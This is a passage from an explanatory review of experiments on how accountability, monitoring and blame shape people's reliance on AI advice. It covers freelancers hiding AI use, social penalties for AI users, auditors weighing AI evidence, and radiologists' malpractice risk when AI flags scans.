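People who do blame the AI may find that others disagree. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns that pairing an employee with AI for morally sensitive work, such as lending or hiring, can lead people to hold the employee more responsible than they otherwise would, even when the error came mainly from the AI. A manager who expects to share the blame because ALEX-3 wrote the budget could therefore be badly wrong about S. She would check less on Thursday and could then get all of the blame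 on Friday.

### Explanations and responsibility

Companies often add explanations to AI advice so that users can judge it better. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations also make people treat the AI as responsible for the decision. In an online experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, both before and after seeing a machine-learning classifier's prediction. Of these, 102 also saw how the car's features had influenced the prediction. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was wrong half the time, and they never told participants how well they were doing.

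Over the 12 cars, participants switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one an average of 0.6 times, and from a right answer to the AI's wrong one about once. The advice therefore made them slightly less accurate overall.

Matschak and colleagues report that explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and those who considered it more responsible followed more of its wrong advice. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent followed less of its wrong advice. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations help people evaluate the advice but also encourage them to leave the decision to the AI.

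Only the first link in this chain comes from random assignment. The relationship is much weaker when people who saw explanations are compared directly with people who didn't. Seeing explanations correlated at only 0.10 with holding the AI responsible and about 0.11 with following wrong advice. With 200 people, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that adding explanations shifts responsibility to the AI.

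The correlation between responsibility and following wrong advice is stronger, at 0.32, but the causation could run in either direction. Participants answered the questions about responsibility after judging all 12 cars, and one question equated responsibility with contribution. Someone who had changed several answers to match the AI could truthfully say that it had contributed to the outcome. Such answers would produce the correlation even if feelings of responsibility had no effect on participants' decisions.

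Overall, people who found the AI more transparent switched more often to both its right and its wrong answers, by almost exactly the same amount. By the earlier measures, they relied on it more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Matschak and colleagues suggest reminding users that the final decision is theirs, or requiring them to justify accepting a recommendation that changes their first answer, but they tested neither. A similar reminder did not increase checking in Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment. Requiring a justification is closer to accountability, but it comes after the person has decided. At that point, Tetlock's participants mostly defended the position they had already taken.

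### Giving the AI a vague goal

A person can also use AI to distance herself from something she would be ashamed to do herself. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*. Participants rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others instructed a machine to report for them.

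People's honesty depended heavily on how they gave instructions. When people reported their own die rolls, about 95 percent were honest. When they had to write explicit rules for the machine, such as what to report after rolling a three, about 75 percent were. When they only had to set a goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, no more than about 16 percent chose full honesty. People setting a goal could cheat by asking for profit, without having to tell the machine to report a six when the die showed a three, as they would with explicit rules.

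This experiment is about moral distance, the feeling of being removed from a wrong you helped cause. It doesn't test expected review, because it didn't compare people who expected someone to question their instructions with people who didn't. It also concerns deliberate cheating for money, whereas most errors in AI-assisted reports are unintentional.

Köbis and colleagues' results are still some of the clearest evidence that the way people direct an AI depends on what they are willing to be responsible for. An analyst using a model to draft a case for renewing a supplier's contract could tell it to leave out the supplier's lawsuit, or she could ask for the strongest possible case and accept a draft that happens not to mention the lawsuit. If her manager can read the session record, the first instruction would be hard to explain, while the second looks like ordinary work. Expecting someone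 to read the record might therefore make people's instructions more honest, or it might make them vaguer. The results can't show which, and counting only explicit requests to mislead would miss the vaguer instructions.

### Separating blame, monitoring and the right to object

A company that makes someone responsible for an AI's errors usually changes several things at once. The person may take the blame for mistakes, work under closer monitoring and gain the power to challenge the AI's output. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, have registered two experiments that try to separate these changes. Participants will forecast demand for products from two numerical features, most of them with help from an AI tool. The main outcome is weight on advice, and the researchers will also measure forecast accuracy.

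In the first experiment, some participants learn that they are responsible for the tool's errors, while others learn that an outside analytics team is responsible for monitoring and correcting those errors. If the second group relies on the tool more, they may be glad that someone else will take the blame, or they may reasonably think that a tool monitored by a team makes fewer mistakes. The researchers also vary what participants know about how the tool was built and how reliable it is, but that alone won't show which explanation is right.

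The second experiment should help more, because it varies who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. If blame alone changes how much people rely on the tool, that would support Wiles's explanation. If monitoring changes it, that would be closer to an effect of expected review, but only if participants understand that someone is monitoring them and not only the AI. It is unclear from the public description whether they will.

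Each experiment will have about 400 participants in five groups of about 80. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, so the experiments could easily miss a modest effect. They may also be a weaker test of advance predictions than the registration suggests. Dharanikota and Ilango say they wrote the plan before collecting data, but they registered it on March 30, 2026, after the intervention's listed start date of January 10. The registration lists the trial as ongoing until December 2027 and reports no results.

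## Workers whose evaluator can see how much AI they used

Monitoring can show a reviewer both whether the work is right and how much of it came from an AI. A worker may expect the reviewer to think less of her for using AI, even if the result is good. An analyst whose manager can read the session record may check a debt figure because she worries about leaving an error in the report. She may also use the model less, or use it where the manager can't see, because she worries about looking dependent on it.

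### Freelancers competing for a second job

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) describes an experiment that separates these worries. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 freelancers in the United States through the online marketplace Upwork. Each had to label 50 blurred photographs, choosing from 16 categories such as bear, clock and truck. After each choice, workers saw an image classifier's recommendation. If it disagreed with them, they could only keep their own answer or switch to the classifier's. They knew that the classifier was right 85 percent of the time and that it sometimes missed images that people find easy.

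The job paid $10. About 30 percent of the workers would be invited to repeat it for $20, and a human resources specialist's scores would influence who was chosen. Almog told all the workers that the specialist had been told to consider only who would be most accurate in another session of the same task, with the same AI help.

For 150 workers, the specialist saw only the percentage of final answers that were correct. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew in advance what the specialist would see.

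| | Specialist saw accuracy only | Specialist also saw AI use |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Seconds spent on the first answer | 21.3 | 23.4 |

Workers switched to the AI's recommendation less often when the specialist could see them do it, and their final accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points. Both differences were significant at the 1 percent level. The specialist could also see this drop, and accuracy was the only thing that was supposed to count. Someone who always accepted the recommendation would have scored about 85 percent, so workers already relied on the AI too little when their use was private, and making it visible worsened the problem. They may have spent slightly longer on their first answers, but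 those answers were not detectably better.

Almog explains the drop with a simple model. Let p be a worker's chance of being right if she keeps her answer, and κ the AI's chance of being right. If the evaluator sees only accuracy, she should switch when

p ≤ κ

If the evaluator also marks her down for switching, she should switch only when

p ≤ κ − λ

where λ is the penalty for one more switch, measured in accuracy. With a κ of 0.85 and an invented λ of 0.15, she would keep any answer that she thought had more than a 70 percent chance of being right. This would cost her some accuracy, but only on images where her own answer was nearly as good as the AI's.

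The workers lost more than that. In the data from workers whose AI use was private, Almog randomly reversed 14 percent of the switches. The average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the 20.3 points that workers gained when their AI use was visible. So those workers did about as badly as if they had given up switches at random, and they lost more than half a correct answer, on average, for each switch they gave up. They may have been too confident in their own answers to know which switches were worth keeping.

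The size of the loss depends on the task. No worker was more accurate alone than the AI, so using it less was almost certain to lower accuracy. On tasks where people often know better than the AI, the same reluctance could do no harm or even help. The experiment had no group without a reviewer, so it shows how people respond to having their AI use seen, not to review in general.

### What workers feared the evaluator would infer

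After the task, Almog said he would leave feedback on workers' public Upwork profiles. They could choose one of three closing sentences, which described them as hardworking, skilled, or confident in their own judgment. Almog also told workers whose AI use had been visible that he would state in the feedback whether they had used AI more or less than average. He reminded them that heavy use might concern future employers and said that the sentence they chose could help address those concerns.

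Among workers whose AI use was private, 11.9 percent chose the sentence about confidence, compared with 25.8 percent of those whose evaluator could see how much AI they used. The shares choosing effort and skill were both lower in the second group. Almog concludes that workers fear looking unsure of their own judgment if they rely on AI. In a later questionnaire, 283 workers rated confidence as the least important of the three traits to signal to employers in general, but the most important when working with AI.

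This is better evidence than a questionnaire alone, because workers thought future employers would read the sentence. But effort was still the most popular choice in both groups, at 57.3 and 48.7 percent. Workers who expected the feedback to call them light users of AI might also have chosen the sentence about confidence because it fit that description. Comparing the choices of heavy and light users would help distinguish this explanation from fear.

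Almog thought workers might worry less if the specialist already knew they were good. He told half of those whose AI use was visible that he had assured the specialist of their strong record on the platform. This did not help, as switching fell by 4.6 percentage points among workers who read the reassurance and by 4.0 among those who didn't. Workers often said the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

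The estimates are too imprecise to rule out that the reassurance offset up to about half of the drop. The reassurance also didn't address the fear that Almog later identified, because the specialist was told that these were good workers but not that good workers follow AI advice. Workers seem to have guessed that the specialist disapproved of AI and adjusted to that opinion, much as Tetlock's participants did when they knew their audience's politics. Telling workers that the specialist saw accepting good advice as a sign of good judgment would have been a more direct test.

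The workers' guess had some basis. Almog asked 93 rehired workers to score 20 profiles of other returning workers. He gave them a better chance of being paired with the people they scored highly, and paid them partly according to their partner's accuracy in the second job. Each percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, while each percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36. Three extra switches therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. However, all 93 had earlier read the reminder that heavy AI use might concern employers, which may have led them to penalize it.

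People also avoid visible AI use when no job depends on it. In Almog's companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants followed less AI advice because they worried about how they might look, even though nobody's opinion of them affected their pay. This reduced their chances of earning a bonus. The effect was stronger among minority participants, whereas the Upwork experiment showed no sign of a difference by ethnicity.

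### What observers think of people who use AI

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) tested how people expect to be judged for using AI and how others actually judge them in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*. Dolan (2025) describes their four experiments in *People who use AI may pay a social price*.

In the first study, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, easier to replace, less competent and less diligent. They also said they would be less likely to tell others which tool they had used.

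In the second, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from another source or no help. Participants thought the employees who used AI were lazier, less independent, less diligent and less competent than those in both other groups. This penalty appeared regardless of the employee's age, gender or occupation, which the researchers varied across 384 descriptions. Employees who got other help did not suffer the same penalty, so participants were reacting to more than the need for help.

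The penalty depended on how much the observer used AI. In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. Their pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while managers who were frequent users tended to prefer daily users.

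The penalty for using AI also depended on the task. In the fourth experiment, 1,006 people judged candidates for manual work, such as taking notes by hand, or digital work, such as sending personalized emails. People who didn't use AI themselves thought candidates who did were lazier and a worse fit, especially for manual work. For digital work that clearly suited AI, the penalty disappeared, and people rated AI users as a slightly better fit.

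The analyst's work is mostly digital, so the fourth experiment suggests that a manager who uses AI herself might not mind the analyst using it. But the observers in these experiments had only read about the people they judged. Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker for someone with a long-standing reputation for hard work. Almog's reassurance was meant to imitate such a reputation, and it didn't change workers' behavior. Reif could still be right, because Almog measured what workers did in anticipation of being judged, not what observers thought, and workers could keep avoiding AI after their managers had stopped minding it.

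Other studies find the penalty in several settings but disagree about where it is weakest. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people criticize using AI for practical tasks, such as writing code, far less than using it for tasks that maintain personal relationships. But *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers who reviewed identical code rated its author's competence 9 percent lower on average when they believed the author had used AI. Using AI for code may not seem uncaring, but colleagues can still take it as a sign of weak skills.

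Familiarity with AI may not always make people judge its use less harshly. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated fictitious advertisements for family doctors. They considered doctors who said they used AI less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The effect was stronger among younger people, who might be expected to be more used to AI.

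### Hiding the use of AI

Workers who expect a penalty for using AI can use it less, or they can use it and not disclose it. Most evidence about hidden use comes from asking people, and someone who hides it from her manager may hide it from a researcher too. Almog cites a study by Ling, Kale and Imas, who found that people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey with little at stake. Surveys therefore probably understate both how often people use AI and how often they conceal it.

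Almog's experiment provides a rare measure of behavior. His university's ethics committee worried that publishing workers' AI use could harm them, so he asked the workers concerned whether they wanted it left out of their feedback, and told them he would remove it for everyone if even one person objected. About 30 percent objected. More may have wanted it removed, since anyone who expected a colleague to object had no need to do so themselves. But workers lost nothing by objecting, and asking an employer not to publish something is milder than deceiving one.

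Interviews help explain why workers conceal their AI use, though they can't show how common concealment is. Workers interviewed for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) removed signs of AI from their work because they expected colleagues to look down on it. One said of older colleagues that it was "just best not to agitate them" by mentioning a faster method. Concealment also kept workers from learning their colleagues' methods. One worker found out that colleagues were using AI only by seeing it on their screens.

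Other people hide their AI use because they fear losing access to it. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom gained a great deal from AI. Of eight whose employers had banned it, five said they used it anyway. Another participant, whose employer allowed AI, told the employer about their use only in general terms because a fuller account might lead to restrictions. A record of AI use could threaten these workers' access to it as well as their reputation.

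Some workers don't consider it concealment to leave their AI use unmentioned. In *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study based on interviews conducted by the AI system Claude, workers could describe AI as an efficiency if they still delivered what was expected of them. They limited their use of it when the writing had to sound like them or they had to be able to defend it as their own. Similarly, the analyst might see no need to mention that the model formatted her tables, but hesitate to let it write her verdict on the supplier.

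### What electronic monitoring does to performance and stress

Employers monitored workers electronically long before chatbots existed, for example by measuring typing speed, recording calls or tracking location. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples totaling 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but found that it increases stress.

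Their preliminary version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), covers 73 samples and 17,512 people and shows how the results vary with the kind of monitoring. The table gives correlations, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. A positive number means monitored people performed better or felt more stress than unmonitored people.

| Kind of monitoring | Task performance | Stress |
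|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19) | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) |
| To appraise performance or prevent losses | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.17) | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.22) |
| For administration or safety | 0.20 (0.03 to 0.36) | 0.16 (−0.04 to 0.37) |
| For no stated purpose | −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.07) | 0.19 (0.08 to 0.30) |
| Continuous | 0.02 (−0.06 to 0.10) | 0.18 (0.12 to 0.25) |
| Periodic, or stored for later viewing | 0.17 (−0.03 to 0.38) | 0.21 (0.12 to 0.30) |

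The preliminary version reported a small overall benefit for task performance, but the published article did not keep that conclusion, so it deserves little weight. The link between monitoring and stress is more consistent but modest, since a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation. Explaining the purpose of monitoring seems to matter, since monitoring for no stated purpose had no detectable benefit. Workers also had more favorable attitudes when employers were open about what they monitored, but too few studies had tested whether openness improves performance or reduces stress.

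Averages across such different jobs could hide benefits in some of them. *The Invisible Eye?* found that call-center employees handled calls better when they were assessed more often, although this is a correlation.

### Whether this applies to AI session logs

A stored log of the analyst's session most resembles monitoring that records work for someone to view later. In their preliminary analysis, Ravid and colleagues found more stress under that kind of monitoring and an uncertain effect on performance. But they finished both versions of the analysis before ChatGPT was released, so their results apply to chatbot logs only by analogy.

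The analogy is loose because a log contains more than output. If the analyst asks the model what a debt covenant is, or tries out a theory about the supplier that turns out to be silly, the log records it. Ravid and colleagues treat monitoring of people's thoughts and feelings as the most invasive kind. A log records only the thoughts people type, but they often ask a chatbot things they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague. Across six samples in the preliminary analysis, more invasive monitoring was associated with worse performance (a correlation of −0.22, with a wide confidence interval).

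The analyst might ask fewer basic questions and guess instead. She might also skip follow-up questions that would have exposed an error, because a long exchange makes her look confused. Or she might check more, because the log would show if she had copied a figure straight into the report. The research on monitoring doesn't show which response is most common, since it measured overall performance rather than how people questioned or checked an AI.

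### What the reviewer gains from the record

The manager might object that she can't hold the analyst accountable for using AI badly if she can't see how the analyst used it. The record does contain information that the finished report leaves out. It could show that the analyst never asked about lawsuits, or whether the analyst asked for a balanced assessment or a one-sided case. If the model misread a scanned table, the manager could use the record to find other reports that used the same table.

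None of these benefits requires knowing what share of the model's suggestions the analyst accepted. In Almog's experiment, that share was the only extra information the specialist had, and the specialist couldn't tell from it which answers were wrong. Letting the specialist see it still raised the workers' errors from 20.9 to 23.6 per 100 images. If a reviewer who sees only the results catches half of the 20.9 errors, about 10.5 remain. A reviewer who also sees the record would have to catch about 56 percent of the 23.6 errors to leave the same number. The reviewer might well be able to do that with a detailed record, but not with just a count of accepted suggestions.

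A worker can also keep her AI use out of the company's log by using a personal account. If the analyst does this, her manager may think she works more independently than a colleague who used the approved tool openly, even if the colleague checked every figure. Penalizing visible use could therefore make the log less complete and less useful for tracing errors.

*The Fabricated Front* recommends that employers define what a person must contribute instead of policing AI use. The manager could ask the analyst to link each important figure to its page in the filing and write the verdict herself, but let her use the model for the rest. The manager might also agree to open the full log only after finding a serious error. The analyst would then have less reason to avoid useful advice but would still have to show where her figures came from. The manager would need to open a few of the links, because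 the analyst could add them without reading the pages, much as Chang's forecasters could earn process points with clicks. A version of Almog's experiment could test the idea by showing some evaluators how often workers accepted AI advice and showing others only which sources the workers consulted.

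## Auditors and radiologists who may have to defend a decision

An auditor or a radiologist may have to defend a decision to an inspector or a jury years later, often because it turned out badly. By contrast, an analyst whose manager reads her report on Friday soon learns what the manager thought of it. The auditor and the radiologist face outcome accountability with a long delay, which gives them a reason to care about defensibility (how easily they could justify a choice to a reviewer) as well as about being right.

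When people use AI, the decision most likely to be right can differ from the one that is easiest to defend. An AI's estimate may be more accurate than a colleague's but harder to explain to an inspector, which would discourage auditors from using it. A radiologist, on the other hand, may be fairly sure that an AI has flagged a harmless shadow but act on the flag anyway because she knows that ignoring it would look bad in court.

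### Who may read an auditor's file

Auditors check whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. Senior associates do much of the detailed work, and managers and partners review it. The audit firm's own quality reviewers may read the audit file later, and so may inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States. If the company collapses, investors may sue the auditors, and a jury may have to decide whether they were careful enough.

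*Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) describes two older findings about auditors that resemble Tetlock's. Auditors who expected a review but didn't know the reviewer's views justified their conclusions more thoroughly than auditors who expected no review. But when subordinates knew which conclusion their supervisor preferred about a client's ability to stay in business, they were more likely to supply evidence that fit it.

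### The same evidence from an AI or a human specialist

Some accounting figures are estimates that auditors lack the expertise to evaluate alone, so their firm's specialists help them. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested whether auditors give a specialist's evidence less weight when the specialist is an AI system. An earlier conference version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment with 170 senior associates from the four largest accounting firms, with an average of about four years' experience.

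The participants audited a fictional bank's allowance for loan losses, the amount a bank sets aside for loans it doesn't expect to recover. Their firm's evidence suggested that the allowance was too small, which would overstate the bank's earnings by $28 million. The firm and the bank disagreed about how much the property securing the loans had risen in value. The firm had used three property price indices, while the bank had used only the two that gave the highest values. The bank's management was confident in its method and wanted no adjustment. Participants then decided how large an adjustment to recommend.

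Some participants read that the firm's evidence came from in-house human specialists, and others that it came from the firm's AI system, Amadeus. The evidence and the description of its accuracy were the same in both cases. The researchers also varied how the bank had updated its property values, either by applying detailed market data uniformly or by leaving the method to the judgment of its loan officers and credit analysts.

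| How the bank made its estimate | Adjustment proposed, human specialists | Adjustment proposed, AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers' and analysts' judgment | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |
| Uniform method with market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |

When the bank had used the uniform method, auditors proposed adjustments $8.6 million smaller if their evidence came from the AI rather than from people. The source made no detectable difference when the bank had relied on its staff's judgment. Similarly, in the 2022 article, auditors proposed smaller adjustments when the contradictory evidence came from AI, particularly when the client had used relatively objective inputs.

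The result in the conference version depends on excluding 29 people who couldn't correctly identify the source of the evidence or the bank's method. Without them, the finding that the source mattered more under the uniform method has a one-tailed p-value of 0.02, or just under 0.05 on the usual two-tailed test. Including them raises the one-tailed p-value to 0.16.

If the pattern is real, defensibility is one possible explanation. An auditor who accepts the bank's figure can put the market data in the file and show each step. If she accepts the AI's figure, she has to defend a number she may not be able to reconstruct. But an inspector might well find accepting the bank's figure harder to defend, since she would have sided with a client that picked the two most flattering indices out of three, against her own firm's evidence. The conference version also notes that regulators have criticized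 auditors for relying too little on human specialists and have worried that they will rely too much on new technology, so an auditor who wanted to please an inspector would have had trouble deciding how much to rely on the AI.

All of the participants were auditors doing a familiar kind of task, and the researchers did not vary whether the auditors expected a review. The auditors might trust software less than people regardless of who reads the file. Commerford and Holman (2022) suggest that auditors may use whether a specialist is human as a mental shortcut, particularly when they aren't thinking hard. If so, a review that made them think harder might reduce the bias against AI. However, Aghazadeh and colleagues' summary of earlier research points the other way. In studies of financial reporting, people generally gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than to a human's, especially when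 the risk of inspection was high.

How a firm describes its AI may also matter. Gies College of Business (2025), reporting on later research by Ulla and Commerford, says that a firm's description of an AI's ability to adapt influences how much users trust and rely on it.

### A house valuation for a lender

Aghazadeh and colleagues tried to vary accountability by changing a decision's purpose. An operating decision is about what to do, such as whether to sell an asset, while a reporting decision is about what to tell outsiders, such as what the asset is worth. The researchers expected people to feel more pressure to justify reporting decisions because outsiders may question the reported figure.

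In the experiment, 410 online workers imagined that they owned a house and estimated its value from photographs, basic facts and the prices of similar houses. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell, and others had to report it on an application for a small business loan. Participants then received a second opinion from either Val Jones, a real estate agent, or eValEstate, an online valuation algorithm. Half of them also read that 90 percent of this adviser's estimates came within $5,000 of the sale price. The advice was always 6 percent below the participant's first estimate. There were eight groups, one for each combination of purpose, adviser, and whether participants saw the accuracy rate. The table gives each group's average weight on advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted).

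| Purpose of the estimate | Agent, no accuracy rate | Agent, 90% accurate | Algorithm, no accuracy rate | Algorithm, 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to sell | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Reporting to a lender | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The researchers had predicted that, in the lending groups, knowing the accuracy rate would raise the weight people gave the algorithm's advice less than the weight they gave the agent's. They reasoned that people who expect scrutiny would notice that 90 percent accuracy means being wrong one time in ten, and that people forgive algorithms less readily than humans. The results fit this prediction, as knowing the accuracy rate raised the weight on the agent's advice from 0.58 to 0.79 but left the weight on the algorithm's about the same. The evidence is modest, because the combined effect of all three factors was again only just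 significant by a two-tailed test. The algorithm's advice also had less room for an increase, since its weight was already 0.72 without the accuracy rate.

The 0.72 figure is more relevant to defensibility, although the researchers hadn't predicted it. People who had no accuracy rate gave the algorithm much more weight when reporting to a lender than when deciding whether to sell. The weight they gave the agent didn't change. The researchers think people reporting a value want to look objective, and that an algorithm helps them do so.

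The researchers tested this explanation on another 101 people, who all had to report a value to a lender and could choose a human or an algorithm as their adviser. Of those told to be objective, 54 percent chose the algorithm, compared with 37 percent of those told to be accurate, but the difference was not significant at the 5 percent level. Participants considered humans more prone to bias and algorithms more prone to error. A borrower worried about being accused of inflating the price may therefore feel safer with an algorithm, while an auditor worried that an inspector will find a mistake may feel safer with a human specialist.

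Across all eight groups, reporting to a lender increased the weight on advice from 0.61 to 0.70. The increase was 0.12 for the algorithm and 0.06 for the agent, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). So the experiment gives better evidence that having to report a figure increases reliance on advice of any kind than that it increases reliance on algorithms in particular.

It is also a weak test of expected review. No lender ever read the estimates, and participants in the lending groups were only slightly more concerned about being able to justify their use of the advice (3.82 against 3.44 on a seven-point scale). Someone filling in a loan application may also move toward a lower figure because overstating a value on a legal document is risky. That risk can't fully explain the result, because people who got the agent's advice without an accuracy rate moved no further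 when reporting to a lender. The participants were also online workers, not accountants.

### Missing something the AI flagged

Radiologists work with evidence that other people can re-examine after the outcome is known. *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases over 30 years. Diagnostic errors were involved in 71.3 percent of radiology claims, compared with 27.6 percent in other specialties. In a survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, more than 52 percent of breast radiologists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

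Hindsight is part of the problem. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality, jurors can see it for themselves and find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. An AI system can point out an abnormality before the radiologist decides. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images. A jury could therefore later see both the AI's mark and the report that dismissed it.

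Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues on how jurors might react. More than 1,300 people considered hypothetical cases in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality. They blamed the radiologist more if an AI system had found it. According to Penn State's account, participants were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when the AI's interpretation matched the radiologist's than when it differed. Bernstein told Brown that missing an abnormality the AI correctly finds could be worse for radiologists than missing it without AI.

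Some simple arithmetic illustrates how this could affect a radiologist who wanted only to protect herself. Let q be the chance that a flagged spot is a real bleed, M the penalty she expects for dismissing a real one, and F the penalty for reporting one that isn't there. She should report the spot when

q × M > (1 − q) × F

or, rearranged, when q is greater than F / (M + F). With an invented F of 2 and M of 48, she should report any spot that has more than a 4 percent chance of being real. If the AI's flag makes jurors harsher and raises M to 98, she should report any spot with more than a 2 percent chance. She would then send more healthy patients for further tests. Whether that is bad for patients overall depends on how much harm a missed bleed does compared with an unnecessary test, and jurors' reactions to an AI flag have no obvious connection with that balance.

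The penalty also depends on what jurors know about the AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that mock jurors judged a radiologist who disagreed with the AI less severely if they also learned its error rates. This is reasonable, because even a fairly good system can be wrong most of the times it flags a scan. If 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 18 of those and 82 healthy scans, it finds 90 percent of the bleeds, but 82 of its 100 flags are false alarms. Jurors who hear only that "the AI found the bleed" may not realize how often a radiologist has to dismiss its flags. Radiologists who use such tools do notice the false alarms. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 18.5 percent of the 65 radiologists surveyed agreed that false alarms were infrequent enough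 to be acceptable.

Bernstein's team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affected whether jurors found her at fault. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a malpractice case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a scan that AI had flagged as abnormal. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75 percent of the mock jurors found the radiologist at fault if she had reviewed the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 percent if she had reviewed it twice. If the groups were about equal in size, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

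The radiologist missed the bleed either way, so the second look made her decision easier to defend but no more accurate. In practice, a second look might find bleeds that the first one missed, which would benefit patients as well. It could also become a formality that radiologists record mainly for a future jury. AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, notes that the experiment can't predict the outcome of real cases, and that nobody knows whether a second look would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

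### Accepting or rejecting a recommended dose

Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI advice. Courts traditionally compare a doctor's care with what other doctors normally do, so following unusual advice seemed risky. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults.

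Each participant read about a patient with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted a hospital's AI system about a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

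In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, whereas American courts often let a jury decide. They collected the data in 2023 and 2024.

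| AI's recommendation and doctor's decision | US adults, 2021 paper | US adults, 2026 paper | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| High dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(A higher number means a more reasonable decision. The 2026 paper prints the figure of 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

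In the 2021 paper, people rated how reasonable a doctor's decision was, and matching the AI's recommendation raised the rating more than following standard practice did. Matching the AI added 1.22 points, whether the doctor gave the standard dose or the high one. Giving the standard dose added a separate 0.68 points, whatever the AI had recommended. When the AI recommended the high dose, people therefore rated a doctor who gave the standard dose slightly less reasonable than one who followed the AI.

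The American results in the 2026 paper have the same order but much smaller differences. The AI's support raised ratings by only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before, and accepting the high dose was no longer rated detectably more reasonable than rejecting it. All three groups in the paper still rated accepting standard advice as more reasonable than rejecting it. The German physicians seemed to give the AI the most credit, since they rated the doctor who accepted the high dose about as reasonable as the one who accepted the standard dose.

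Everyone who gave these ratings already knew that the patient had been harmed, so a doctor who rejected the AI's advice appeared to have turned down the dose that would have worked. Before treatment, a doctor can't know which dose will work, and her risk of being sued also depends on how likely each dose is to cause harm. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's confidence that the AI's advice will hurt the patient can and should outweigh the legal advantage of following it. Their experiment, unlike Bernstein's, did not include a doctor without AI, so it can't show whether having the AI increases a doctor's legal risk.

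### Following a wrong suggestion

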